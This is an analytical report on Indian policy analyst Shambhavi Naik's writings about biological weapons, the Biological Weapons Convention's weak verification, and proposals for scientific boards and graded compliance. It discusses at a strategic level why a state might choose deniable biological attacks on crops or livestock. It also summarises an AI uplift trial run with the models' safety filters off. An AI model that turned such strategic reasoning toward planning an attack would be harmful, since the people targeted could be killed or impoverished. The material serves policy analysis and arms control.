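# Shambhavi Naik on Biosecurity and Biological Weapons Governance: A View from India

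## Shambhavi Naik's work and the treaty against biological weapons

Shambhavi Naik is a cancer biologist turned policy analyst at the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, India. Since 2019 she has written about how gene editing and related techniques change who might want biological weapons, whether the international treaty against them can cope, and what India should do at home. The treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), has been in force since 1975. It bans an entire class of weapon but gives nobody the job of checking that its members comply. Naik mostly tried to work around that gap in her earlier proposals, but she tries to close it in her latest.

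Naik earned her doctorate at the University of Leicester and then spent over three years as a postdoctoral researcher at NCBS and InStem, two life-science institutes in Bengaluru. She also holds a postgraduate qualification in public policy from Takshashila. She signed her work as a research fellow there in 2019 and as head of research by January 2022.

Naik is chairperson of the Advanced Biology programme at the Takshashila Institution, according to the institution's undated page, *Shambhavi Naik*. The University of Kent's *Dr Shambhavi Naik*, from July 2024, also gives only that title. The International Science Council's *Dr. Shambhavi Naik*, a profile updated in September 2024, and the ANU National Security College's *Shambhavi Naik* list her as head of research as well. This report follows the Takshashila page because it comes from her employer.

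Naik has held several advisory roles relevant to the subject. She helped develop the World Health Organization's guidelines on the governance of gene editing and sat on the committee that drafted India's risk assessment for genetically modified crops. Her role closest to the treaty is on an expert group of the International Science Council, a Paris-based federation of scientific unions and academies. The council's *Announcing the ISC Expert Group for the Biological Weapons Convention* lists ten specialists, from countries including Panama, Uganda and Pakistan, who were to give the treaty's delegates independent scientific advice. Naik began this work in October 2024 and attended two days of the member states' talks in Geneva that December, as she recounts in a Takshashila Institution blog post, *What is new at the BWC?*

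### The writings in order

In a newspaper column of 12 April 2019, *Advanced gene editing may mutate into WMDs*, Naik urged India to invest in biodefence. The long discussion document *Assessing Measures for India to Tackle Biowarfare Threats* followed eleven days later and covers the history of biological weapons, the treaty's weaknesses and India's exposure. Naik's magazine article *Biological Weapons* (2019), published in an issue dated January to June, condenses the same case and cites the discussion document.

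After the pandemic, Naik returned to the subject with a Takshashila colleague in *The New Bioweapons Peril* (Naik and Ramanathan, 2022), which weighed the reasons a government or an armed group might have for using or not using biological weapons, and proposed a scientific board for the treaty in place of traditional inspections. In January 2023 the Observer Research Foundation, another Indian think tank, published Naik's *Reevaluating Bioweapons Amid Global Political Fragility*, on how weak international institutions might make a covert attack tempting. It was first published as a book chapter, *Gene Editing and the Need to Reevaluate Bioweapons*. That June, Todi and Naik (2023) brought the idea of a scientific board to the G20, the forum of the world's largest economies, in *BWC Scientific Experts Group to Combat Biological Threats*, written for its think-tank network, Think20. Zakaria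 and Naik's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, written for the International Science Council's expert group and published in July 2025, sets out a graded way of judging whether members keep to the treaty.

Other papers address the subject only indirectly, including Think20 briefs from 2023 on outbreak-response teams and on stockpiles of medical supplies. Naik's newest paper in the Takshashila Institution's *Research* catalogue, from August 2025, is about brain-computer interfaces, so the July 2025 paper is her most recent long treatment of biological weapons among these works.

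Naik's writings show a change of mind, or at least of circumstances, about verification, the process of judging whether a member complies with the treaty. In the 2019 magazine article, she wrote that diplomats had given up on verification, and she looked for a cooperative substitute. After the Geneva talks of December 2024, she reported broad agreement among delegations that the treaty needs a verification mechanism, and the 2025 paper sketches one. Sana Zakaria of the research institute RAND Europe is that paper's first author, other members of the expert group contributed, and diplomats commented on the draft, so not everything in it is evidence of what Naik alone would propose.

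### Safety, security and dual use

*Biosafety* covers the practices that prevent accidental exposure to dangerous biological material, or its accidental release, such as wearing protective clothing, training staff and disposing of waste safely. *Biosecurity*, in its narrower sense, covers measures against deliberate misuse, such as controlling who may enter a store of samples. A laboratory needs both, and lapses in biosafety can also weaken biosecurity. Naik and Ramanathan warn that laboratories with poor safety records may also be vulnerable to someone with bad intentions.

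Naik often uses "biosecurity" broadly. In the January 2023 brief, Naik counts a natural disease as a biosecurity threat if it can do serious damage to human life, and treats its origin as secondary to catching it early and limiting its spread. This is sensible for a health ministry, since the first days of an outbreak call for much the same response whatever the cause. It is less helpful for a weapons treaty, because better hospitals reduce the harm from an attack but do not help one government find out what another is doing in its laboratories.

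*Dual use* makes that second question so hard. Zakaria and Naik apply the term to biological technologies that are designed for beneficial purposes but that others could misuse. Vaccine production is the standard example. As Naik pointed out in the April 2019 document, it relies on many of the same processes as weapons work, so the equipment alone does not show its owner's purpose. A narrower term, *dual-use research of concern*, refers to legitimate life-science research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm.

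### What the treaty forbids and what it asks

The BWC banned countries from making and storing germ weapons. The Geneva Protocol, which governments concluded after the First World War, had banned only their use in war. In 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up its own biological weapons and destroy its stocks. The April 2019 document mistakenly says that the United States joined the treaty that year, but the Convention did not open for signature until 1972.

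Naik counted 182 member states in 2019. The treaty's secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, put the number at 189 in September 2025 in its background paper *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025). Four more countries, including Egypt and Syria, have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and Israel has neither signed nor ratified it.

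Under Article I, the treaty's central ban, members must never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological agents or toxins whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile ends.

Whether a holding is lawful therefore depends on its purpose, and the treaty contains no list of forbidden microbes. A hospital laboratory may lawfully keep a small sample of a dangerous bacterium to develop a diagnostic test, because both the type and the amount fit that purpose. Holding the same bacterium in a quantity that no diagnostic or vaccine programme could explain would break the treaty. Because the article applies to agents whatever their origin or method of production, it covers organisms that scientists alter with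 tools that did not exist in 1972. Zakaria and Naik ask whether the treaty also covers devices that read and write brain activity, which some military thinkers discuss as instruments of "cognitive warfare". On a plain reading it does not, unless the devices involve a biological agent or a toxin.

Naik finds this wording too loose. In 2019 she objected that nobody had defined which quantities are justified or what counts as a peaceful purpose, and that research on defences against biological weapons requires scientists to hold the same agents that worry others. She asked for the clause on quantities to be clarified. But her own account of the biology weakens the case for a fixed limit. Biological agents multiply, so a country can regrow a large stock from a tiny one, and a numerical threshold would be more likely to catch a careless vaccine maker than a careful violator. The vague wording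 has also kept Article I from going out of date. Its main drawback is that any judgement requires information about what the holder intends.

Article IV requires each member to take the measures necessary to prohibit and prevent the forbidden activities within its own territory. One of the questions Naik raised in 2019 was whether the treaty should deal with terrorists and other non-state actors, who cannot join it. It already does so indirectly, by obliging governments to stop them. The weakness is that no outside body is responsible for noticing when a government passes a poor law or fails to enforce a good one.

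If one member suspects another of breaking the treaty, Article V provides for consultation between the two or among all members. Article VI allows a member to complain to the United Nations Security Council, and members must assist any investigation the Council starts. Naik regards this route as one reason the treaty is "toothless". The Council's make-up supports her view, because its five permanent members all belong to the BWC and each can veto a resolution, including one that would start an inquiry into itself or an ally.

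Article X makes the treaty attractive to countries without large biotechnology industries. Members undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology, and have a right to take part in it. In August 2026, governments were still arguing about exporters refusing sales on security grounds. CBW Events reports in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that exporting countries wanted to keep control over their own transfer decisions, while importing countries wanted a remedy against refusals. Naik heard a related worry in Geneva in 2024, that some governments might use a planned assistance scheme to obtain commercially valuable technology that has little to do with biosecurity.

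### Yearly reports and four staff

The treaty relies on written reports instead of inspections. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year, in what they call *confidence-building measures*, to reduce suspicion about one another's biological work. They expanded the reporting forms in 1991 and revised them in 2011. The forms now cover, among other things, research centres and laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. Reports for the previous calendar year are due by 15 April.

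Naik calls the reporting system voluntary, while the Indian Express (2025) describes a politically binding commitment that has applied to every member since 1992. These descriptions are compatible because governments have promised one another to report, but the promise is not legally binding. In 2019, Naik wanted to make reporting mandatory, with penalties.

Participation was poor at first. Naik cites figures for 1987 to 1995, when only 70 of the then 139 members sent in declarations and only 11 took part in every round. It has since improved a good deal. By 12 September 2025, 108 governments had filed in that year's round, and the Implementation Support Unit expected the total to pass the previous record of 113. That is still well short of the current 189 members. Even if every member filed, the main difficulty would remain, because each government writes its own report and no inspector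 checks its accuracy.

The Implementation Support Unit is the nearest thing the treaty has to an institution. Member states created it in 2006 and fund it entirely. It is part of the Geneva branch of the UN's disarmament office. Naik often compares its staff of three with the roughly 500 people at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the sister treaty on chemical arms. Her figure of three is now out of date, because the Review Conference of late 2022 decided to add a fourth staff member.

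One extra post barely changes the contrast, which Naik attributes to poor funding. Funding explains only part of it, because the two bodies also have different mandates. The chemical weapons body enforces a treaty, verifies the destruction of stockpiles and consults a scientific advisory board of 25 members. The BWC unit's mandate is to organise meetings, collect the yearly reports, encourage new countries to join and match requests for help with offers. A staff of forty would do this work better, but under the same mandate they would still have no authority to enter a laboratory.

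In the 2019 magazine article, Naik doubted that the treaty deserved much credit for the absence of mass biological attacks since the Second World War. She argued that the weapons were unreliable and could infect the side that released them, which was deterrent enough. By the end of 2024 she was calling the treaty largely successful, with no recorded case of biological warfare by a state. That is a little too generous, given her own earlier work. Naik and Ramanathan recount that the Soviet Union ran the world's largest biological weapons programme while belonging to the treaty, and that an anthrax leak from one of its facilities killed at least 60 people in 1979. They add that the white-minority government of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, is thought to have used anthrax against cattle.

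Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports from Geneva, credits the treaty with a major part in keeping these weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators feared. Nobody can observe the same half-century without the treaty, so how much credit belongs to law and how much to biology is a matter of judgement. The Soviet programme does show, however, that a country can sign the treaty, remain a member and keep making the weapons.

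The members have been trying since 2023 to agree on improvements in a working group open to all of them. The group covers seven topics, including verification, scientific advice and assistance under Article X. It decides by consensus, so any one delegation can block agreement. Its last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its report is due to go to the next Review Conference in 2027.

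## How new biotechnology changes the threat, and whether to restrict it

Naik argues that new biotechnology is removing the drawbacks that have kept governments from using biological weapons. She thinks more people could make such weapons, and that the weapons could become precise enough for a government to want them again.

When discussing access in the April 2019 document, Naik pointed to CRISPR, which changes DNA more cheaply and precisely than earlier techniques, and to gene synthesis, which makes DNA from chemicals. Researchers were making more of their work free to read, and anyone could buy much of the equipment without a licence. Governments can track the materials a nuclear programme depends on, but Naik noted that gene editing has no critical component they could control in the same way.

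The claim about precision matters more for governments. If an attacker could protect its own forces in advance, or limit whom a disease affected, it could use a biological weapon for sabotage instead of mass killing, and the victim might mistake the damage for a natural outbreak. In the January 2023 brief, Naik wrote that a cleverly designed attack might never be identified. She cites no case of a weapon tailored to a person or an ethnic group, so this part of her thesis is a forecast.

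Naik also thinks discussions of the threat neglect farming. An attack on crops or livestock could cause hunger, heavy losses or dependence on a foreign supplier without directly killing anyone. A changing climate makes such an attack easier to disguise, because farmers already face pests in unexpected places. In 2020 locusts damaged crops across several Indian states, including areas where swarms had not appeared since the 1970s. Naik and Ramanathan add that other countries could use an outbreak as a pretext to restrict the victim's farm exports, so even a small outbreak could be expensive.

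Her evidence on the technology is thinner. She relies on Insect Allies, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA that aimed to protect crops by using insects to deliver genetic changes. In 2018 outside researchers warned that other countries might see it as weapons work. Naik went further in 2019 and wrote that someone could abuse the technology before its designers could make it useful. Yet in the same passage she describes its present use as very limited and in need of fine-tuning.

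### What a government would weigh

Naik and Ramanathan write that a government deciding whether to launch a covert biological attack would consider attribution (whether the victim could work out who was responsible), effectiveness and downsides.

The discussion of attribution starts with a study of terrorism by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who examined 18,328 attacks between 1998 and 2008. Investigators identified the perpetrators in only 42 per cent of cases. But for attacks that killed ten or more people in NATO countries, Australia, Japan or Israel, they succeeded in 36 of 37 cases. Biological attacks are harder to attribute because people may fall ill long after exposure and the agent may closely resemble one found in nature. As in any secret operation, the attacker could still be discovered through prior intelligence or a search at an airport.

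Nobody can say how these risks balance out, because there has been no proven cross-border biological attack since 1945, except with toxins. The terrorism figures do suggest that secrecy is easiest to keep when the damage is small. Investigators may have better tools than the 2023 brief implies. Zakaria and Naik list several forensic methods that could help show whether an agent is natural or engineered, and who made it.

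Naik and Ramanathan rate biological weapons poorly for battlefield use. A commander cannot plan an operation around an illness that takes days to appear, spreads at an uncertain speed and may reach friendly troops. They see more use for these weapons in disrupting an economy, lowering morale or forcing a rival to divert money from other priorities. Delay and doubt about the cause matter less for those aims, but the attacker still needs the damage to be reliable, and a mild disease that spreads easily could reach the attacker's own citizens or allies. A further limit, which the paper does not discuss, is that a government that hides its part in an attack cannot use it to extract a concession, because the victim does not know whose demands to meet.

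The downsides for an attacker depend on how likely the victim is to identify it and how much exposure would harm it. The first state to mount a serious attack would break a norm that is nearly a century old, and others might punish it to restore the norm. Among armed groups, a doomsday cult may welcome exposure, whereas separatists who want other countries to recognise them have a reason to look law-abiding. Naik and Ramanathan therefore expect governments to prefer limited weapons that are hard to trace, and armed groups to prefer ones that kill many people. They foresee use in assassination, terrorism, civil war and limited attacks on another country's forces or farms, and as a last resort by a regime about to fall.

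Countries that rely on nuclear deterrence would struggle to deter limited biological attacks. In 1970 President Nixon defended giving up American biological weapons by saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em". India's nuclear doctrine, which otherwise rules out striking first, makes an exception for "major" biological and chemical attacks. Neither threat is believable as a response to an attack that sickens cattle, especially if the attacker also has nuclear weapons. The victim would have to turn to sanctions or cyberattacks, and sanctions depend on other countries caring about the norm against biological weapons. Naik and Ramanathan fear that a series of minor, deniable attacks would weaken that norm until biological attacks became as common as cyberattacks.

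The reasoning about deterrence is sound, but little supports the prediction. The paper's precedent is Rhodesia, where the evidence remains unclear and the government was fighting insurgents, not a foreign power that could retaliate in kind. Governments have been able to use natural animal and plant diseases for deniable sabotage for decades, yet the paper identifies none that has done so against another country since 1945. Anyone who expects this restraint to end has to show that technology has changed governments' incentives.

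### Have the barriers fallen?

Naik and Ramanathan cite a survey of 42 senior policymakers and technical experts, reported in November 2018 by Wilton Park, an agency of the British Foreign Office. More than three-quarters agreed that advances in biotechnology had lowered the barriers to acquiring biological weapons and could make the weapons more selective and controllable. The survey is a fair guide to what informed people feared in 2018, but it does not measure how hard it is to acquire such weapons.

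In the 2023 brief, Naik notes that the first human genome took 13 years and about $1 billion to read, while by 2023 a laboratory could read one for between $300 and $1,000. But being able to read DNA cheaply does not show that an attacker could make a weapon, handle a dangerous organism or use it to any effect.

The record of armed groups gives the sceptics more support. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with ample money and trained scientists, tried to use anthrax in the 1990s and failed, then turned to the nerve agent sarin. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Rajneesh infected 751 people in Oregon with *Salmonella*, hoping to sway a local election, but they used an ordinary bacterium. The recent plots that Naik and Ramanathan describe, in Germany, Indonesia and the United States, date from 2018 to 2020, when CRISPR was already common in laboratories. All involved plant toxins,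 and the authorities foiled them.

Some scholars of past weapons programmes attribute such failures to a lack of *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn through practice and from experienced colleagues, and cannot get from written instructions. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues this in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), drawing on state programmes and Aum Shinrikyo. If she is right, free journals and cheap kits remove only the lesser obstacles to making biological weapons.

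Naik has moved some way towards this view. In April 2019 she called the expertise for gene editing with CRISPR "easy to obtain" and mentioned kits for use at home. The 2023 brief says that building a biological weapon with gene editing still takes expertise and infrastructure, a sentence Naik had already used in the earlier book chapter. The change is smaller than it looks, because her 2019 magazine article conceded that making a virus from scratch requires both expertise and infrastructure, and the April document noted that armed groups had so far lacked the necessary expertise. Editing a gene and building a weapon are different tasks, and in 2019 she moved too quickly from one to the other. The later wording fits the evidence better, and it implies that governments and trained scientists are a more serious concern than amateurs.

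### What AI adds

In the 2019 magazine article, Naik mentioned AI as a way to search large collections of genetic data for help in designing a weapon. AI has a larger place in the 2025 paper, where Zakaria and Naik warn that a threat could come from a network of small laboratories equipped with AI-enabled biological design tools and benchtop DNA synthesisers, which let users make DNA on site. Inspectors who watched only the highest-containment laboratories would miss such a network.

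The best experimental evidence concerns a different kind of AI, the general-purpose language models behind chatbots. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that modelled virus production, using a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models with safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five in the internet-only group (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance easily explains. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This fits the argument about tacit knowledge, since a video can show a manual technique that text can only describe.

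The models may have helped a little. People who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit. They had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect.

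The trial has other limits as evidence about an actual weapons effort. The researchers provided a working laboratory and the materials, which a real novice would have to obtain. The models used are well over a year old. The trial also did not test trained biologists with the specialised design tools that worry Zakaria and Naik. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a model's mistakes where novices cannot, so trained people may gain more from AI than beginners.

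Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since taken a cautious line on a newer system. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic treats the model as reaching its threshold for the synthesis of non-novel chemical and biological weapons, but not the higher threshold for novel ones. It explains that the model's weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human expertise. This does not contradict the trial, because Hong and colleagues measured what beginners achieved in a laboratory with models from 2025, while Anthropic was judging the capabilities of a 2026 model to decide on its safeguards.

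The same month, Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The scientists may not have been building a weapon, but the statement shows that the company's concern extends to people with scientific training.

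### Ban, pause or regulate

In the 2023 brief, Naik opposes a ban on gene editing or *gene drives* and would regulate them instead. Gene drives make a chosen gene pass to all of an organism's offspring, and scientists are developing them against malaria and dengue. The benefits she lists are treating genetic disease, improving harvests and conserving endangered species. Thousands of laboratories use gene editing for good ends, and she considers the risk of somebody engineering a weapon low by comparison. Naik and Ramanathan would set stricter rules for more hazardous combinations of technique and organism.

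This is a good argument against banning a general tool. A ban would stop much useful medicine, while a government with a secret programme would ignore it. The argument is a weaker defence of any particular experiment, because we cannot judge how much damage one dangerous project could do from the number of harmless laboratories.

Some critics of pathogen research object to *gain-of-function* research, in the narrow sense of experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2011 virologists engineered a strain of H5N1 bird flu that passed easily between ferrets, and one of them called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". In 2014 a group of scientists, the Cambridge Working Group, urged researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible assessment of the risks and benefits. They mainly feared that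 a laboratory accident could start a pandemic, and they thought safer methods could answer many of the same questions.

Naik's 2019 account gives the main argument against restriction, that scientists use more virulent strains to test vaccines. Naik and Ramanathan include the ferret study among work that carries a "small but non-negligible risk" of accident or malice, but they do not call for such research to stop.

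American policy has swung between these positions. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Naik calls this a ban, though it applied only to federal money. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after repeated pleas from scientists, and the health department began to review proposals for research likely to create enhanced pandemic pathogens before funding them. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, that covered more organisms and made research institutions more responsible for spotting risky work.

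The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that took a harder line. It ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern such as China and Iran. It also directed officials to suspend other federally funded research of that kind until they had revised or replaced the 2024 policy, which they had 120 days to do. The order also called for a strategy to cover research without federal funding, which the 2014 pause had not covered.

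Naik would allow research by default and add scrutiny as the hazard grows, while the 2025 order stopped a category of work first and left the detailed rules for later. Her default is better for gene editing in general. The case for a pause is much stronger for the few experiments intended to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous, since stopping them affects few laboratories and an accident could affect everyone. Naik's case against banning gene editing doesn't rule out such a narrow pause. These experiments are difficult to define, however, and a loose definition would also stop routine vaccine work.

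AI companies face a similar problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic changed the model's filters in August 2026 to block about 85 per cent fewer biology requests. The filters had been catching too many harmless requests. Anthropic kept its restrictions on dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, which is close to the graded approach that Naik and Ramanathan recommend for laboratories.

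Naik also wants India to spend more on gene-editing research as a defence. A country facing an unfamiliar pathogen needs its own people and equipment to identify it and develop a treatment quickly. Britain is making a similar investment in AI. In October 2026, the UK Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* announced a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats, with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments.

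Defensive research also creates risk, because it gives more people the skills and access an attacker would need. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory had sent them.

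## Whether compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention can be checked

Even before the treaty existed, governments argued about whether anyone could police a ban on biological weapons. In 1968 a British ambassador said that a fully effective system was "beyond the wit of man". France and Sweden were disappointed when the treaty included no system for checking compliance. The arms-control researcher James Revill traces the dispute since then in *The BWC Working Group*, a chapter of the collection *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*.

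Inspectors check compliance with the chemical weapons treaty in a way that the doubters thought impossible for biology. The treaty's members have agreed on lists of chemicals and permitted quantities, and inspectors visit plants that handle them. Before the pandemic, they carried out 241 inspections a year. They can check quantities because a chemical does not increase by itself. If a factory buys 100 tonnes of a listed ingredient and can account for only 90, the inspectors know to ask about the other 10.

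This kind of bookkeeping does not work for microbes because they multiply. A culture that doubles ten times becomes about a thousand times larger. Naik and Ramanathan add that an attacker may need less of a biological agent than of a chemical one.

They quote three objections that Ronald Lehman, then director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made in 1991. Biological production sites are dual-use, and weapons plants have no distinctive "signatures". Inspectors who failed to find a secret site would create false confidence that the country was complying. And inspections intrusive enough to find one could expose military and commercial secrets to foreign spies.

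The worry about false confidence is weaker than the other two. Checks that sometimes fail can still deter a government that cannot predict when they will succeed. India's diplomats accepted in *Statements/Interventions during the Fifth Session of BWC WG* (2024) that perfect verification may be unattainable, but they still wanted to raise the risks and costs of cheating. Trade secrets are a more serious problem, because an inspection can harm a company by exposing them even when nobody is cheating.

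### VEREX and the failed protocol

By 1991 the Soviet anthrax leak had led several governments to want verification re-examined, while others still thought the treaty impossible to verify. As a compromise, the members set up VEREX, a group of government experts, to examine only the scientific and technical side of verification. It met in 1992 and 1993, identified 21 possible measures and concluded that some of them would strengthen the treaty.

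In 1994 a special conference gave the Ad Hoc Group, a separate body from VEREX, the job of negotiating a legally binding protocol. VEREX itself did not negotiate anything. Naik and Ramanathan conflate the two and say the United States rejected VEREX's scheme in 2001, but it rejected the Ad Hoc Group's draft protocol.

D. B. Venkatesh Varma, who took part in the negotiations for India between 1997 and 2000, describes them in *Negotiating the Protocol to the BWC*, another chapter of the same collection. The delegates worked on a shared draft and put disputed wording in square brackets. After 23 sessions more than 1,000 brackets remained, and the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a 210-page compromise text. On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would no longer support the negotiations. The US government thought the protocol would miss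 secret programmes and expose American biodefence work and company secrets. Varma adds that the United States had by then developed its own means of monitoring its adversaries, so it had less to gain from shared inspections.

The United States took most of the public blame, but according to Varma, other countries also raised major obstacles. Russia wanted agreed definitions and thresholds, and opposed investigations of unusual outbreaks. China, India, Pakistan and Iran wanted the protocol to set common criteria for national export controls, which Western countries resisted. The European Union wanted visits to verify countries' declarations, whereas the United States would accept visits only as a gesture of transparency. India wanted intrusive inspections for countries that worried it, particularly its neighbours, and strong protection against frivolous accusations.

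Naik and Ramanathan blame the failure of verification on governments' wish to protect their biotechnology industries from espionage and harassment. A scheme without intrusive inspections could address that concern, but Varma's account suggests that the disputes over trade and definitions would have remained.

### A new treaty without inspections

In 2022 Naik and Ramanathan proposed a renewed treaty with a permanent scientific board of scientists and clinicians from the member countries. The World Health Organization and the Global Health Security Agenda, an international partnership on outbreak preparedness, would also have seats. The board would report on incidents and new technologies. It could also invite other organisations to investigate outbreaks or leaks, even in countries outside the treaty, though Naik and Ramanathan do not explain why such a country would let investigators in.

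The board's main tool would be a risk index that rates a technology and an organism together, since either may be harmless without the other. Gene editing applied to an influenza virus would score high, while keeping ordinary *E. coli* in a laboratory would score low. The index would also account for local health care. Naik and Ramanathan point out that Americans worry about Ebola and anthrax, but pandemic flu or vaccine-resistant measles could be disastrous in India.

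Laboratories would then follow a *common minimum programme* of ethics training, protective practices, control of materials and safe disposal. Existing accreditation schemes cost too much for many start-ups and small firms in poorer countries, so the requirements would rise with the scale and risk of the work. The programme is the most practical part of the proposal because a country could adopt it without waiting for a treaty.

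An international database would record normal patterns of disease and the genetic changes in natural pathogens, to help scientists recognise an outbreak that somebody had caused. The authors suggest that a significant change, "say affecting more than 1000 individuals" over three months, could trigger an international health response. That threshold fits poorly with their expectation that governments will prefer small, deniable attacks. An attack on cattle or crops also might not make anyone ill.

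The members would also help one another respond. They could agree on a standard time for detecting an unusual outbreak, perhaps 72 hours, and build the laboratories needed to meet it. Countries that share a problem could form subgroups, as Australia, Bangladesh, India and Malaysia could for the Nipah virus. Rapid diagnostic technology would go to those who need it, even if this upset some pharmaceutical companies.

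Finally, the treaty would set penalties for developing biological weapons and for ignoring biosafety standards. Naik and Ramanathan set traditional verification aside because governments will not accept it, but they concede that penalties are hard to enforce without mandatory verification. They expect that sanctions might apply only to overt cases, such as toxins and visibly engineered organisms, while the weapons they fear most look natural. Their treaty would make the world better at coping with an attack but would do much less to establish who was preparing one.

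Todi and Naik proposed a Scientific Experts Group in 2023. Governments may accept it more readily than a new treaty, but scientific advice alone does not give anyone the authority to check a laboratory.

### Grades instead of a verdict

In their 2025 paper, Zakaria and Naik want verification to build confidence among members, deter cheating and help detect a violation when something suspicious happens. They treat it as a continuing assessment because dual-use research rarely allows a simple yes-or-no answer.

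Zakaria and Naik begin by rejecting watchlists of pathogens, on which the 2022 board would partly have relied. Someone could alter a harmless organism that is on no list, and governments that trusted the list would feel safer than they were. Zakaria and Naik would instead look for indicators such as unusual outbreaks in people, animals or food supplies, odd purchases of laboratory equipment, hacking of biological data, sudden pressure on hospitals and abrupt export controls. This approach is more flexible than a list, but most of these signs have innocent explanations, and many countries would have shown several of them at once in early 2020 as COVID-19 spread.

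Members would also agree on what each must do at home, such as overseeing dual-use research, protecting genetic databases from hackers and making sellers of synthetic DNA check their customers. A central body would judge how far each country had done so. It would compare the yearly confidence-building reports with what governments tell the WHO under the International Health Regulations, the rules on reporting disease threats. It would also draw on records kept under UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors, and on public material such as scientific papers and patents.

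Cross-checking would spare small governments some duplicate paperwork and could expose contradictions. If a country reported an unusual outbreak to the WHO but left it out of its treaty report, the central body could ask why. However, a government that lied carefully would give both bodies the same account, so the most valuable evidence is what comes from outside governments' own reports.

The central body would start with off-site measures, such as satellite images and analysis of trade data, and turn to more intrusive on-site measures if the evidence or another member's complaint justified them. On-site measures might include portable DNA sequencers and sensors that detect pathogens in air or water. Zakaria and Naik think that many of VEREX's 21 measures overlap, for example those on interviewing, monitoring and examining laboratory staff. They overstate what some of their own additions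 can do. For example, they suggest blockchains, which make records hard to alter unnoticed but don't prevent false entries.

Members would plot each measure on a grid by cost and deterrent power to choose among them. The measures include on-site inspections, disease surveillance, licences for gene-synthesis companies and screening of social media. The grid is a sensible way to organise the argument, but the paper has no data on how well any of these measures deters.

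Each country would receive one of five grades based on the results. An alternative scale would use almost the same criteria to rate a country's *resilience*, meaning its readiness to detect and deter violations.

| Compliance grade | The country's record | What could follow | Resilience level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Meets every requirement | Recognition of responsible behaviour | Agile |
| Substantial | Reports, but some measures are inadequate | No specific penalty | Integrated |
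| Satisfactory | Reports; measures are inadequate in every category but improve each year | A stronger case for more resources | Defined |
| Unsatisfactory | Reports; measures are inadequate in every category and do not improve | Help at first; after five years of failure despite help, a closer review and visits | Fragmented |
| Incomplete | Does not report | Questions and help at first; after several years, limits on funding | Undisclosed |

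Two invented countries illustrate the grading. Norland has reported inadequate measures in every category for six years and has made no progress, so its grade is unsatisfactory. If it has received help throughout, it has passed the five-year limit, and experts may review its work and visit before it gets more help. Sudland used to file good reports but has stopped, so its grade is incomplete, whatever the state of its laboratories. Officials would ask why it stopped and offer help, and if it went years without reporting, they might restrict its funding.

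Norland has been open about its failings and may receive visitors, while Sudland has gone quiet and risks only money, so a government with something to hide would do better to stay silent. Both penalties depend on the country wanting aid. If Sudland is rich, it loses nothing, yet rich countries are more likely to have the laboratories that worry their neighbours. The paper allows for "other means" of responding to prolonged silence but doesn't specify them. Without a stronger response, the grades would put the most pressure on the countries with the least capacity.

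### The well-documented cheat

A third country with excellent paperwork, safe laboratories and a hidden weapons programme would earn the top grade unless satellite images, trade data or other outside evidence exposed the programme. Zakaria and Naik say that full compliance shows responsible behaviour in curbing biological weapons and does not rule out accidents or bioterrorism. This is a fair reply about leaks and terrorists, but it doesn't address a government making the weapons itself.

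The name of the grade adds to the problem, because a government would naturally present "fully compliant" as proof of innocence and create the false confidence that Lehman warned about. The resilience scale would be the better one to adopt first. A high score on it would be harder to present as proof of compliance, since a country can be well prepared for an outbreak and still be breaking the treaty. Zakaria and Naik offer that scale as a "reassurance index" in case members find compliance too difficult to judge.

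They leave it to a separate investigation to determine whether a member has violated the convention. An unusual outbreak or an unexpected feature of a pathogen could trigger one. Investigators would ask whether the release was accidental or malicious, and whether a state or someone else was responsible. They would then assign the offending member one of four findings: accidental neglect, wilful neglect, malicious intent or unknown intent.

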